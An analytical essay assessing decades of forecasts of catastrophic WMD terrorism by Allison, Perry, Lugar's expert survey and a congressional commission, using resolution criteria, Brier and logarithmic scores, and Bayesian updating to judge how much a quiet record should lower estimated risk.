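# How much to update on decades without catastrophic WMD terrorism

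## What was predicted and what happened

Terrorism with weapons of mass destruction (WMD) is the use of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons by people not acting for a government. Some authors also include radiological devices, or "dirty bombs", which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. WMD terrorism can range from a poisoning that kills nobody to the destruction of a city. Here, a catastrophic attack means a terrorist attack with a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon that kills thousands of people or more.

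Since the 1990s, prominent American policymakers and academics have warned that a terrorist attack with weapons of mass destruction was close, and a few gave a probability and a time frame. Former US secretary of defense William Perry, Harvard professor and former assistant secretary of defense Graham Allison, and a commission created by Congress all put the odds at about one in two over periods of five to ten years. Those periods have passed without a catastrophic attack.

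People disagree about what to conclude from the lack of a catastrophic attack. Sceptics see a run of false alarms and would give less weight to any similar warning today. Allison, in his 2018 article *Nuclear Terrorism*, attributes it to some mixture of luck and successful prevention, and does not concede that the original estimate was wrong. The terrorism analyst Peter Bergen, writing in the West Point journal CTC Sentinel (2026), accepts that the old fears were hype but still thinks that artificial intelligence and synthetic biology may make the next decades worse than the last. Weighing these positions requires knowing what the forecasters said, which is a little more complicated than the retellings suggest.

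### From a probability to an annual rate

An even chance over six years is a more alarming forecast than an even chance over ten, and comparing the two takes a common unit. The annual rate is the expected number of attacks per year that a forecast implies. Suppose that attacks come at random, independently of one another, at a steady average of r per year. The chance of seeing none in T years is then e^(−rT), and the chance p of seeing at least one is 1 − e^(−rT). Solving for r gives:

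r = −ln(1 − p) / T

A 51% chance of at least one attack in ten years corresponds to a rate r of 0.0713, or about 7.1% a year, because the natural logarithm of 0.49 is −0.713. Dividing 51% by ten gives 5.1%, which is too low, since an attack rate of 5.1% a year would produce only a 40% chance over the decade.

A small yearly risk adds up over a long period. Allison illustrates this with an argument he credits to the investor Warren Buffett. If the chance of an attack is 10% every year for 50 years, an attack at some point is 99.5% likely. If the yearly chance is 1%, that likelihood falls to 39.5%. Buffett acted on this reasoning by forbidding his reinsurance companies to cover nuclear terrorism. The actual danger rises and falls, so the yearly figure is best read as an average over the period.

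### Allison's forecast and his bets

Allison's warnings go back at least to April 1995, when he wrote in the Washington Post that without "a determined program of action" Americans had every reason to expect nuclear terrorism against American targets before the end of the decade. He gave no probability for this prediction. The political scientist John Mueller, who has long collected such statements, reproduces it in a dated list, *Terror predictions* (2012).

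Allison gave a probability in his 2004 book, *Nuclear Terrorism: The Ultimate Preventable Catastrophe*. He had at first meant to argue only that an attack was inevitable on the current path and preventable on another. Referees told him that policymakers would want to know how likely an attack was now, on their own watch, so he added that unless governments changed course, terrorists would "more likely than not" carry out a nuclear attack on America within the next ten years. In 2018 he recalled the forecast as covering a terrorist nuclear explosion "somewhere in the world", a much easier condition to meet than an explosion in the United States. *Nuclear Attack a Worst-Case Reality?*, an April 2008 opinion piece in The Washington Times, reports that he restated the deadline as 2014 and the condition as governments staying "on autopilot", doing no more and no less than they were already doing.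 Whether that condition held is disputed.

Allison offered to bet on this forecast, staking $51 against $49. Those stakes break even at a probability of 51%, which matches his forecast (0.51 × $49 = 0.49 × $51). The New York Times columnist Nicholas Kristof took a tenth-size version of the bet, which he described in *An American Hiroshima* (Kristof 2004). If no terrorist nuclear strike occurred anywhere in the world by August 2014, Allison would owe him $5.10, and otherwise he would owe Allison $4.90. Kristof put the chance at 20% over ten years, which he called a wild guess. On that guess, the bet's expected value to him was about $3.10.

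Other bets, with sceptical colleagues, ran to 31 December 2014. Allison lost them and wrote in 2018 that he was happy to. Such bets are a crude test of who understood the danger better, because Kristof, who put the probability at 20%, would have collected the same sum as someone who put it at 0.1%.

The loss did not change Allison's mind. He held that one quiet decade is weak evidence against a forecast of 51%, just as one toss is weak evidence about whether a coin is slightly weighted. As of the end of 2017, he put the chance that terrorists would carry out a nuclear attack anywhere in the world by the end of 2024 at "51 percent or higher". That deadline has also passed without an attack. He treated the decade from 2015 as a second toss, which gives the same 7.1% a year as before, but three of those ten years had already passed without an attack when he made the forecast. If the 51% applied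 to the remaining seven years, the implied rate was about 10% a year. Allison attributed the estimate to his gut, allowed that he might have "slipped from analysis to advocacy", and said that the central point was not whether the odds were 51% or 15%. The difference matters a good deal for measuring the danger, because 15% over ten years implies a rate of 1.6% a year, less than a quarter of the rate implied by 51%.

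### Perry, the Lugar survey and the commission

Perry's forecast implied a higher annual risk than Allison's, but the evidence for its wording is thinner. In the same column, published on 11 August 2004, Kristof reported that Perry gave an even chance of a nuclear terror strike within the decade, "that is, in the next six years". Taken at face value, this implies a risk of 11.6% a year. On the day the column appeared, Perry was speaking at the National Academy of Sciences in Washington. He said in his prepared remarks, Perry (2004), in *Post-Cold War U.S. Nuclear Strategy*, that he had never been as worried that a nuclear bomb would go off in an American city. He gave no odds there, so the only source for the number is Kristof's report.

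In June 2005, Senator Richard Lugar, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, published a broader survey of opinion. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar 2005) tabulated the answers of 85 experts whose opinions he valued. The 79 who estimated the probability of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion" somewhere in the world in the next ten years gave a mean of 29.2%. Later writers often cite this as an estimate of nuclear terrorism, but the question also covered attacks by states. Although most of the group (79%) thought terrorists were more likely than states to carry out such an attack, Lugar did not ask for a separate probability, so 29.2% is an upper limit on what the group would have said about terrorists alone.

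The answers behind the mean also varied widely. One respondent put the ten-year risk at zero and four put it at 100%. The median was 20%, which implies a rate of 2.2% a year, compared with 3.5% for the mean. The 3.5% comes from converting the mean ten-year risk to a yearly rate, not from averaging the experts' individual rates. That average would be infinite, because each answer of 100% implies an infinite rate.

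Lugar asked similar questions about biological and chemical weapons, this time naming terrorists and specifying a "major" attack with "numerous fatalities". The mean ten-year estimates were 32.6% for biological weapons and 30.5% for chemical weapons, or about 3.9% and 3.6% a year, and the medians were 20% and 15%. For a dirty bomb affecting a major portion of a city, both the mean and the median were about 40%. Lugar concluded that the combined risk of some kind of WMD attack over ten years might be as high as 70%. The dirty bomb, the least deadly of the four weapons, accounts for much of that total. He had also asked about a five-year period, which had nearly ended by the close of 2009, when a contributor to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) observed that 2010 would have to be a very gruesome year for the five-year estimates to hold up.

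The best-known forecast came from the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, a nine-member body created by Congress. Former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent led it, and Allison was a member. *World at Risk* (2008), the report it delivered on 2 December 2008, opens its executive summary with the prediction that, "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency", a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction was more likely than not to occur somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The commission considered only biological and nuclear weapons, because these could kill the most people, and it thought a biological attack was the more likely of the two. If "more likely than not" means 51%, the rate over those five years and one month is about 14% a year, twice the rate in Allison's book. The phrase covers any probability above one half, so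 14% is the minimum rate it implies.

The Director of National Intelligence publicly agreed with the prediction on the day of its release, according to the commission's progress report, *The Clock Is Ticking* (2009). The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* immediately objected that in more than 100 pages the commissioners never explained how they had arrived at the figure, beyond having talked to many experts. Henry Sokolski, one of the nine commissioners, also criticized the prediction. In an interview that informed the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, he said that it depended on a government estimate under which the attack might be a single letter bomb that killed one or several people. If Sokolski is right, the commission's headline prediction and Allison's "American Hiroshima" share a phrase but describe events of very different size.

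In March 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, told Congress that he put the probability of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% per year, which compounds to 89% over a decade. Allison's Harvard colleague Matthew Bunn built a model from how often terrorists try to acquire a weapon and how likely an attempt is to succeed. As quoted in Lewis (2007), the model gives a probability of just over 3% a year and just under 30% over ten years, close to the mean answer in Lugar's survey.

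| Date | Forecaster | Event | Horizon | Stated probability | Implied annual rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Allison | Terrorist nuclear attack (on America in the book, anywhere in the bets) | Ten years, to 2014 | "More likely than not"; 51% in the bets | 7.1% | No attack |
| August 2004 | Perry, quoted by Kristof | Terrorist nuclear strike | Six years, to 2010 | Even chance | 11.6% | No attack |
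| June 2005 | Experts polled by Lugar | Nuclear attack anywhere, by terrorists or a state | Ten years, to 2015 | Mean 29.2%, median 20% | 3.5% (mean), 2.2% (median) | No attack |
| December 2008 | Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism | Terrorist attack with a biological or nuclear weapon anywhere | To the end of 2013 | "More likely than not", read as 51% | 14% | No catastrophic attack; the forecast set no minimum death toll |
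| May 2018 | Allison | Terrorist nuclear attack anywhere | To the end of 2024 | 51% or higher | 7.1% over 2015–2024; 10% if counted from the end of 2017 | No attack |

Mueller's list has dozens more warnings. Most are too vague to score, but a few are still instructive. In October 2000, Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism official, recalled that President Clinton had put the chance of a chemical or biological attack in the United States within ten years at 100%. That prediction came true in 2001, when someone mailed anthrax to journalists and members of Congress, killing five people.

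### What terrorists did with these weapons

No terrorist has set off a nuclear explosion. Terrorists have carried out chemical and biological attacks, but none up to September 2026 came near the catastrophic threshold. The most instructive case is still Aum Shinrikyo, the oldest that CTC Sentinel reviews. This Japanese apocalyptic cult had tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars, and it recruited trained scientists. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the crowded Tokyo subway and killed 13 people.

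In a passage quoted by The Register (2008), the 2008 commissioners wrote that Aum's failure to cause mass casualties, despite its money and expertise, was a reason not to "oversimplify or exaggerate the threat of bioterrorism". They worried more about biologists becoming terrorists than about terrorists acquiring biological expertise. The obvious example is the anthrax letters of October 2001, which the FBI eventually concluded were sent by Bruce Ivins, a US government biological weapons researcher, acting alone. Ivins was a first-rate specialist with access to secure laboratories, yet the letters killed only five people. However, someone who posts envelopes to named recipients is probably not trying to kill as many people as possible.

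In Iraq, between late 2006 and the middle of 2007, the local branch of al-Qaeda detonated a series of bombs loaded with chlorine. The explosions killed people, but Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the network, told Bergen that nobody was dying from the chlorine. The group's successor, the Islamic State, later used chlorine devices dozens of times against Iraqi troops and Syrian Kurdish forces. From 2015 to 2017 it also made mustard agent, a blistering chemical weapon used in the First World War, and loaded it into bombs and rockets. Bergen gives no death toll for the mustard attacks and describes the agent as weak by the standards of that war. The Islamic State had some 30,000 fighters and, at its height, taxed a population larger than New York City's. Few terrorist groups have had nearly as much freedom to experiment.

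Militants tried to make or obtain ricin, a toxin from castor beans, in Britain in 2003, in Cologne in 2018 and in the Indian state of Gujarat in 2025, but none of them used it.

Meanwhile, attackers using ordinary weapons continued to kill more people with far less effort. In 2016 Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, shot and killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed.

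## Deciding whether a forecast failed

The years since the 1990s have passed without a catastrophic attack, but whether a given forecast failed depends on its wording. Organisers of forecasting tournaments decide whether a forecast came true by using resolution criteria, which they ideally write before anyone knows the outcome. For a warning about terrorism, the criteria have to specify the event, the deadline and any condition on which the forecast depends. Most of the well-known warnings did not specify at least one of these.

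### The event

Allison's 2004 book forecast a terrorist nuclear attack "on America", but in 2018 Allison remembered having written "somewhere in the world". Neither happened, but the book's version missed by more. An attack on America is also an attack somewhere in the world, so the worldwide probability must be at least as high as the American one. If Allison thought half of all terrorist nuclear attacks would hit the United States, a 51% chance of an attack on America within ten years would imply a worldwide rate of 14.3% a year, twice the American rate, and a 76% chance of an attack somewhere within the decade. A decade without an attack counts more heavily against a 76% forecast than a 51% one. The broader wording wasn't new in 2018, since Allison's 2004 bets already covered an attack anywhere, but it makes his forecast look less wrong than the book's wording does.

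A nuclear explosion is easy to recognise, but "weapon of mass destruction" can mean many things. The 2008 commission used the term in its headline prediction but had only nuclear and biological weapons in mind. The US federal statute defines it much more broadly, covering chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as almost any bomb, grenade or mine. Prosecutors used the statute against Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, who with his brother set off two home-made bombs at the Boston Marathon in April 2013, killing three people. A jury convicted him in 2015.

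The Boston attack came eight months before the commission's deadline, so the prediction came true under the statutory definition, which includes ordinary bombs. But under that definition the prediction was worthless, because insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan were setting off bombs all the time. The Cato Institute criticism of the commission recommended abolishing the term "weapons of mass destruction" because it lumps together weapons of very different lethality.

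Some cases are still unclear even if only nuclear and biological weapons count. In the same month as the Boston bombing, a Mississippi man named James Everett Dutschke mailed letters to President Obama, a senator and a local judge containing ricin, a toxin covered by the Biological Weapons Convention. Nobody fell ill, and prosecutors said that Dutschke wanted to frame a personal enemy, which may not be terrorism. Someone determined to defend the commission's prediction could still cite the letters, because the prediction's wording does not clearly exclude them.

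Forecasts about chemical weapons have the same problem. Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq set off chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, well within the ten years that Senator Lugar had asked his experts about. His question specified a "major" chemical attack with "numerous fatalities". People died in the Iraqi attacks, though apparently from the explosives and not the gas. An adjudicator would have to decide whether those deaths count and how many deaths are "numerous". Depending on the decision, the event to which the experts gave an average probability of 30.5% either happened within about two years or did not happen at all.

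The commission set no minimum death toll either. One of its members, Henry Sokolski, objected that a single letter bomb would satisfy its prediction, and that objection is hard to answer. He told the Arms Control Association that the government estimate behind the prediction covered everything from that letter bomb to an "extremely unlikely" nuclear attack, and included the possibility of no attack. His objection does not depend on his other disagreements with the commission. He attached an "additional view" to its report questioning its focus on terrorists, and he wanted more attention to American exports of nuclear technology to countries that could not secure it. In December 2008 the commission's chairman, Bob Graham, pointed out that the anthrax letters of 2001 killed only five people yet cost the government and the economy billions of dollars. His point about harm is fair, but it also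 suggests that he was content to count an attack of that size.

A little over a year later he described a much bigger attack. The Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) sent the president and Congress a report card in January 2010, warning of a probable attack "within a very few years" that would "fundamentally change the character of life for the world's democracies". The anthrax letters, despite the harm they caused, did not do that. The report card also called the original assessment unanimous, although Sokolski had publicly criticised it a year earlier.

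### The deadline

The political scientist John Mueller, in a passage that the Cato Institute quoted, complained that Allison repeated his ten-year forecast in a 2006 article without shortening the period, so that the end date was "an ever-receding target". This is only partly fair, because a forecaster who believes the danger is steady should keep giving the same figure. At a steady 7.1% a year, the chance of an attack is 51% in any ten-year period, whether it starts in 2004 or 2006. Whether two years without an attack should have lowered that figure slightly is a question for Bayesian updating. But the second forecast did not extend the deadline of the first, which still expired in 2014, two years before the second.

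Other warnings in Mueller's collection lack either a checkable event or a deadline. In April 2003 John Negroponte, then US ambassador to the United Nations, wrote of a "high probability" that al-Qaeda would attempt an attack with a nuclear or other weapon of mass destruction within two years. This is nearly impossible to check, because an attempt may leave no public trace. In December 2004 four authors, including the former senators Warren Rudman and Gary Hart, saw "little doubt" that al-Qaeda intended to detonate such a weapon on American soil and could do so. That claim is about intentions and abilities, so it could be true even if no attack ever came.

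The journalist Steve Coll put a better question to about 60 nuclear weapons scientists and terrorism specialists at a conference in early 2005. He asked who thought the chance of a nuclear bomb attack on American soil in "the next several decades" was below 5%, and three or four people raised their hands. However, that period has not clearly ended.

One forecast on the list clearly failed. In November 2003 the writer David Rothkopf reported on a meeting of more than 200 senior business and government executives, almost three-quarters of whom thought a major terrorist strike on the United States was likely before the end of 2004. No such strike occurred, and the specific place and date make the failure indisputable.

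### A wager on a million casualties

Even a forecast that is meant to be precise can be hard to judge. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, predicted on Long Bets, a website for public wagers, that one instance of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within six months, and that those six months would begin before the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. In 2017 the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side for $400, with the winnings going to charity. Pinker argued that an extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened before is unlikely to happen, and that few people want senseless destruction and fewer still have the skill to engineer it.

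Covid-19 was clearly large enough to count. Ridley, a science writer and a friend of both men, counts half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. But the wager excluded natural pandemics, so the outcome depended on where the virus came from. *Wagering on catastrophe* (Rees, 2021), an essay Rees wrote with Pinker, describes how the two conferred when the bet came due in January 2021. Expert opinion then favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner, but they agreed at once to wait because neither could dismiss the possibility of a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

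In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed on a substitute test. Rees would win if at least two of 11 listed public health agencies stated by the end of 2024 that the virus more likely than not came from a laboratory. The test came from Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), a question on a public forecasting site. It resolved "No" on 2 January 2025, so Pinker won. Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, a letter to The Spectator, had already called the original bet too vague to settle and accepted that winning it would not resolve the scientific question. He won even though he had told Ridley that he put the probability of a lab leak at 0.6.

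The substitute test had a clear deadline and a public answer, which the original wager lacked. Its weakness was that it depended on what health agencies were willing to say. Ridley, who believes the virus came from a laboratory, reviewed the list and thought a statement from any of them was unlikely. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had taken no position, most of the others had expressed no view, and Public Health England no longer existed. Metaculus forecasters ended up giving "Yes" a 1% chance. If the agencies would have kept quiet wherever the virus came from, their silence is almost no evidence about its origin.

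The dispute over the pandemic's origin continues. An advisory group to the WHO (2025) reported that it had not received much of the information it needed, and the organisation's director-general said that all hypotheses must remain on the table. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin. The release of the pandemic diaries of Anthony Fauci, the former US infectious disease chief, revived the argument in July 2026, according to Carlson's NPR report *Animal spillover?* (2026). None of this reopens the wager, because its deadline has passed. The answer hardly matters for the record of WMD terrorism, since even a proven leak would have been an accident. Rees's prediction covered error as well as terror, so a leak could have won him the wager without supporting anyone who had predicted a terrorist attack.

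### "Unless governments act"

Both Allison and the commission attached a condition to their forecasts. If the condition does not hold, a conditional forecast is void, neither right nor wrong. Such a warning is not dishonest, and its author may well hope that people will act on it and so void it. But unless the author says beforehand how much action would be enough, the forecast can never be shown wrong, because an attack would confirm it and the absence of an attack would be taken to show that the warning worked.

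Allison stated his condition as "on the current path" in the book, as governments on "autopilot" in The Washington Times, and as the absence of "significant additional preventive actions" in 2018. Under the autopilot wording, the defence almost always succeeds, because any new programme breaks the condition. It also has considerable support under the 2018 wording. Allison lists four summits on nuclear security, at which heads of government made commitments to one another, and a fall in the number of states holding weapons-usable nuclear material from 38 in 2009 to 24 in 2016. Operators shut down or converted more than 50 civilian research reactors that had run on highly enriched uranium. Ukraine held enough weapons-usable material for 15 bombs in 2010 and announced in 2012 that it had given up the last of it, two years before armed groups began seizing government buildings there.

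His bets are harder to defend in this way because, as he and Kristof described them, they had no exemption for government action. Someone who stakes $51 against $49 on those terms is forecasting what will happen, including the effects of whatever governments do in the meantime.

The second forecast further weakens the defence that prevention explains the absence of an attack. In 2018 Allison weighed preventive measures against the dangers that had grown since 2004, including six North Korean nuclear tests, Pakistan's battlefield nuclear weapons and the collapse of US-Russian cooperation on nuclear security. After "reviewing all the pluses and all the minuses", he still put the chance of an attack by the end of 2024 at 51% or higher. If the new dangers had offset the preventive measures, the overall danger had stayed near his 2004 estimate, and prevention cannot explain why no attack occurred.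 His second estimate should have been lower than his first if prevention had substantially reduced the danger.

Allison could reply that the danger fell for most of the first decade and rose again after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014, when much of the cooperation stopped. That is possible, and it would excuse his first forecast but not his second, which already accounted for the preventive measures and was unconditional. He also cannot easily say that governments did much more after he made the second forecast, because the United States withdrew from the agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme, one of the measures he had credited, in the month his article appeared. The second forecast, which ran to the end of 2024 and proved wrong, is therefore the clearest test he offered.

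The Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism set a much higher bar for voiding its prediction, since the world had to act "decisively and with great urgency". The report card of January 2010 is useful here because the commission's chairman and vice chairman, Graham and Talent, decided the grades themselves, almost 14 months into a 61-month period. Of the 17 grades, they gave an F, meaning no attention or action, to the country's ability to respond quickly to a biological attack, the recruitment of national security experts, and the reform of congressional oversight, as homeland security still answered to more than 80 committees and subcommittees. Funding for vaccines and medicines against biological attack was less than a tenth of the estimated need of $3.4 billion a year. The nuclear grades were better, with two Bs, a C, and an "incomplete" for policy towards Pakistan.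 Overall, the commission judged that "the risk has continued to grow".

By the commission's own account, then, there had been no decisive action, least of all against biological attack, which it considered the likelier kind. That makes it difficult to say afterwards that action averted the attack. The report card is limited evidence, though, because it covers less than a quarter of the forecast period and grades only the United States, not the world. The commission was also pressing Congress to adopt its recommendations, which gave it a reason to mark severely. And the worst biological grade was for responding to an attack. Graham and Talent acknowledged progress on preventing one, and gave an A for a review of how the country secures dangerous pathogens and another for a strategy to trace the source of an attack. A defender of the commission could use that progress to argue that action did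 avert the attack, but would have to explain why its leaders thought at the time that the danger was growing faster than the progress.

They also allowed that "fortuitous circumstances" might lower the risk, since hostile groups could become more benign or an attack could fail in execution, as a bomb on a flight to Detroit had the previous month. A forecast should still be judged when this kind of luck occurs, because a probability of 51% already includes a 49% chance that things turn out well.

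### Scoring a non-event

Once the event, the deadline and the condition are settled, a scoring rule can grade the stated probability against what happened. The commonest is the Brier score. Write p for the probability and o for the outcome, with o = 1 if the event occurred and o = 0 if it did not. Then:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A Brier score runs from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst possible. A forecast of 50% gets 0.25 whether or not the event happens. If the event doesn't happen, the score is the square of the forecast probability, so a forecast of 51% gets 0.26, the 29.2% average of Lugar's experts gets 0.085, and a forecast of 1% gets 0.0001.

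The logarithmic score is −ln(p) if the event occurs and −ln(1 − p) if it does not, where p is the probability the forecaster gave the event. Again, lower is better. If the event does not occur, the score equals the implied annual rate multiplied by the number of years, which is the number of attacks the forecaster in effect expected. Allison's 7.1% a year over ten years gives a score of 0.71.

| Stated probability | Brier, no attack | Brier, attack | Logarithmic, no attack | Logarithmic, attack |
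|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% (Allison) | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 29.2% (mean of Lugar's experts) | 0.085 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.23 |
| 20% (Kristof) | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), so it is lowest when p equals q. Exaggerating the danger or playing it down therefore makes the expected score worse. The rules differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. The four experts who gave Lugar a probability of 100% each get a Brier score of 1 but an infinite logarithmic score.

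A forecast of 51% gets almost the same Brier score whether or not the event happens. If the commission's "more likely than not" means 51%, its prediction scores 0.24 if a ricin letter or a letter bomb counts as fulfilling it, and 0.26 if neither does. The phrase could equally mean 90%, in which case the scores are 0.01 and 0.81. The score of a 1% forecast would change even more. Definitions can also make an alarming forecast look perfect. President Clinton reportedly gave a 100% chance of a chemical or biological attack, and because of the anthrax letters, that forecast gets a perfect score of zero under both rules.

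When an attack doesn't happen, the lowest forecast always gets the best score, and someone who said 0% would beat everyone in the table. A single non-event therefore can't show who judged the danger best. Suppose the true chance of an attack over the decade was 20%. Four times out of five there would be no attack, and a forecast of 1% would score better than a forecast of 20%. But the 1% forecast would do so badly in the fifth case that its average score over many such decades would be 0.196, against 0.160 for the 20% forecast (lower is better).

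The same holds for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 51% chance occur about 51% of the time. One forecast yields a frequency of either 0% or 100%, so a single outcome cannot distinguish a calibrated forecaster from a bad one. Measuring the frequency to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 96 independent forecasts, or 960 years if each covers ten years and they run one after another. Showing that 51% is much too high takes far fewer forecasts, because the sceptics' own figures are far below it.

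## What a missed forecast proves: the Bayesian arithmetic

One quiet decade cannot settle whether the chance of an attack was 51% or 1%, but it should change some minds, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. The rule is a theorem of probability that goes back to the 18th-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. For a choice between two hypotheses it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how many times as probable a person thinks one hypothesis is as the other before seeing the record, and the posterior odds are the same comparison afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the record under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. If the ratio is 1, the record gives no reason to change one's mind, and the further the ratio is from 1, the stronger the evidence.

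Suppose Allison puts the chance of an attack in a given decade at 51% and a sceptic puts it at 1%. A decade without an attack had a 49% chance if Allison was right and a 99% chance if the sceptic was. The likelihood ratio is 0.49/0.99, or about one half, so each quiet decade roughly halves the odds that Allison is right rather than the sceptic. Two quiet decades cut those odds to about a quarter of their starting value.

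| Belief in Allison's figure at the start | After one quiet decade | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 69% | 52% |
| 50% | 33% | 20% | 11% |
| 10% | 5% | 3% | 1% |

Everyone in the table moves towards the sceptic, but people who began far apart stay far apart. A reader who was 90% sure of Allison in 2004 would still think him slightly more likely to be right than the sceptic after a third quiet decade. That reader's arithmetic is correct, so any mistake would be in the initial 90%.

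### Allison's coin

In 2018, Allison defended his forecast by comparing it to a weighted coin with a 51% chance of landing heads, where heads means an attack. Even two tails in a row would happen about one time in four. He wrote that showing statistically that his estimate was wrong would take "a lifetime of successive decades" without a successful nuclear attack.

He is nearly right by the usual test of statistical significance, in which researchers reject a hypothesis if it gives the observed result, or a more extreme one, less than a 5% chance. The probability of n quiet decades is 0.49^n, which falls to 5% when n is 4.2, or after 42 years. That is shorter than a lifetime but longer than most careers. After the two decades that Allison forecast, the probability is still 24%.

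Two quiet decades do not refute Allison's 51%, but they do not refute the sceptic's 1% or a forecast of zero either, so passing this test is no reason to prefer 51%. The likelihood ratio is more useful here because it compares the estimates with each other. Two quiet decades are about four times as probable on the sceptic's figure as on Allison's.

In a footnote, Allison draws an analogy with a star investor and asks how many years of above-average results it would take to conclude that the investor has a 60% chance of picking the right stocks. It would take a great many, but only because the alternative is an ordinary investor who is right half the time, and the two would produce similar records. A good year has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, in the star's favour, and a bad year has a ratio of 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Since even a star has bad years, it takes about 150 years on average for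 the evidence to reach 20 to 1 in the star's favour. Forecasts of 51% and 1% are much easier to tell apart, and 43 quiet years are enough to reach 20 to 1 against Allison's forecast.

Forty-three years is still a long time, so Allison is right that nobody could have refuted him by 2018. But officials dividing a budget between nuclear terrorism and other dangers don't need odds of 20 to 1 before they shift some money.

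Allison's argument also depends on his having chosen a figure close to one half, and he recalls that other people were much more confident. After the attacks of September 2001, he writes, anyone betting that the next 16 years would bring no terrorist attack killing more than 100 people in the United States could have got odds of 1,000 to 1. Those 16 years passed without one. Taken literally, the odds imply a rate of about 43% a year and a 0.1% probability of such a quiet record. Compared with a forecast that gave the same record a 50% chance, the likelihood ratio is 1/500, which would turn near-certainty into near-disbelief. A single missed forecast can therefore prove a great deal if the forecaster was confident enough. These odds concerned large attacks of every kind, so they don't bear directly on nuclear or biological weapons, but Allison concedes the general point and doubts that analysts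 understand the fundamentals of terrorism well.

Another weakness of the coin analogy is that it treats the chance as known. A coin known to have a 51% chance of landing heads still has that chance after a tail, but Allison did not know the ten-year chance of an attack. Suppose he had thought in 2004 that it was equally likely to be 75% or 27%, which averages to 51%. A quiet decade is almost three times as probable if the chance is 27% (73% against 25%), so he should then have put more weight on the lower figure, and his forecast for the next decade would have fallen to 39%. If the danger itself has not changed, only someone who was certain of the chance at the start can keep the forecast at 51%.

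On the same assumptions, the two years without an attack before Allison repeated his forecast in 2006 should have lowered the figure from 51% to 48%, a drop so small that no one could be blamed for ignoring it. Not lowering it after a whole decade is harder to excuse, unless new dangers had pushed it back up.

### Twenty-five quiet years

About 25 years have passed since the anthrax letters of 2001. If catastrophic attacks occur at a steady rate of r per year, the probability of none in that time is e^(−25r). The table gives this probability for the rates implied by the best-known forecasts and for some lower rates.

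| Annual rate | Chance of an attack per decade | Whose forecast implies it | Chance of 25 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 75% | Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism | 3% |
| 11.6% | 69% | Perry | 6% |
| 7.1% | 51% | Allison | 17% |
| 3.5% | 29% | Lugar's experts (mean) | 42% |
| 2.2% | 20% | Kristof; Lugar's experts (median) | 57% |
| 1.5% | 14% | | 69% |
| 1% | 10% | | 78% |
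| 0.3% | 3% | | 93% |
| 0.1% | 1% | The sceptic above | 98% |

The commission and Perry made forecasts for five or six years, so their rows assume that the danger stayed at the level they described. The results depend somewhat on the starting date. Counting the 31 years since the Tokyo subway attack of 1995 lowers Allison's 17% to 11%. Counting only the 22 years since he published his forecast, which is a fairer test of it, raises the figure to 21%.

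The record is strong evidence against the highest rates in the table but barely helps to choose among the lowest. Twenty-five quiet years are 26 times as probable at 1% a year as at 14%, so anyone who still believes the commission's rate needs a very good reason. But they are only 1.2 times as probable at 0.3% a year as at 1%. Most of the remaining disagreement between moderate and extreme sceptics is over rates in that lower range, and another quiet decade would do little to resolve it.

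Twenty-five quiet years can also favour a sceptic's estimate over Allison's by at most about 6 to 1, however low the sceptic's estimate is. Under Allison's estimate, the quiet record had a probability of 0.17. Someone who thinks an attack impossible gives it a probability of 1, the maximum, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/0.17.

Published estimates differ by far more than that. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, found estimates of the annual probability ranging from one in three billion, which they credit to Mueller, to more than one in two, which they credit to Allison. They call this a gap of up to nine orders of magnitude. The upper figure is wrong because they read Allison's "more likely than not", which covered ten years, as covering one. Correcting it to 7.1% still leaves a gap of more than eight orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 200 million.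 A quarter of a century without an attack favors the lower estimate over the corrected upper one by only a factor of six.

### The rule of three

Instead of comparing particular forecasts, one can ask for the highest rate that the quiet record leaves standing. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would have given so quiet a record less than a 5% chance. The highest surviving rate r then solves:

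e^(−rT) = 0.05, so rT = −ln(0.05) = 2.996, and r ≈ 3/T

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Medical researchers use it to bound the risk of side effects that have not appeared in a trial. If none of 1,500 patients has a stroke, the upper bound on the risk is 3/1,500, or one in 500. For 25 years without a catastrophic attack, the bound is 3/25, or 12% a year.

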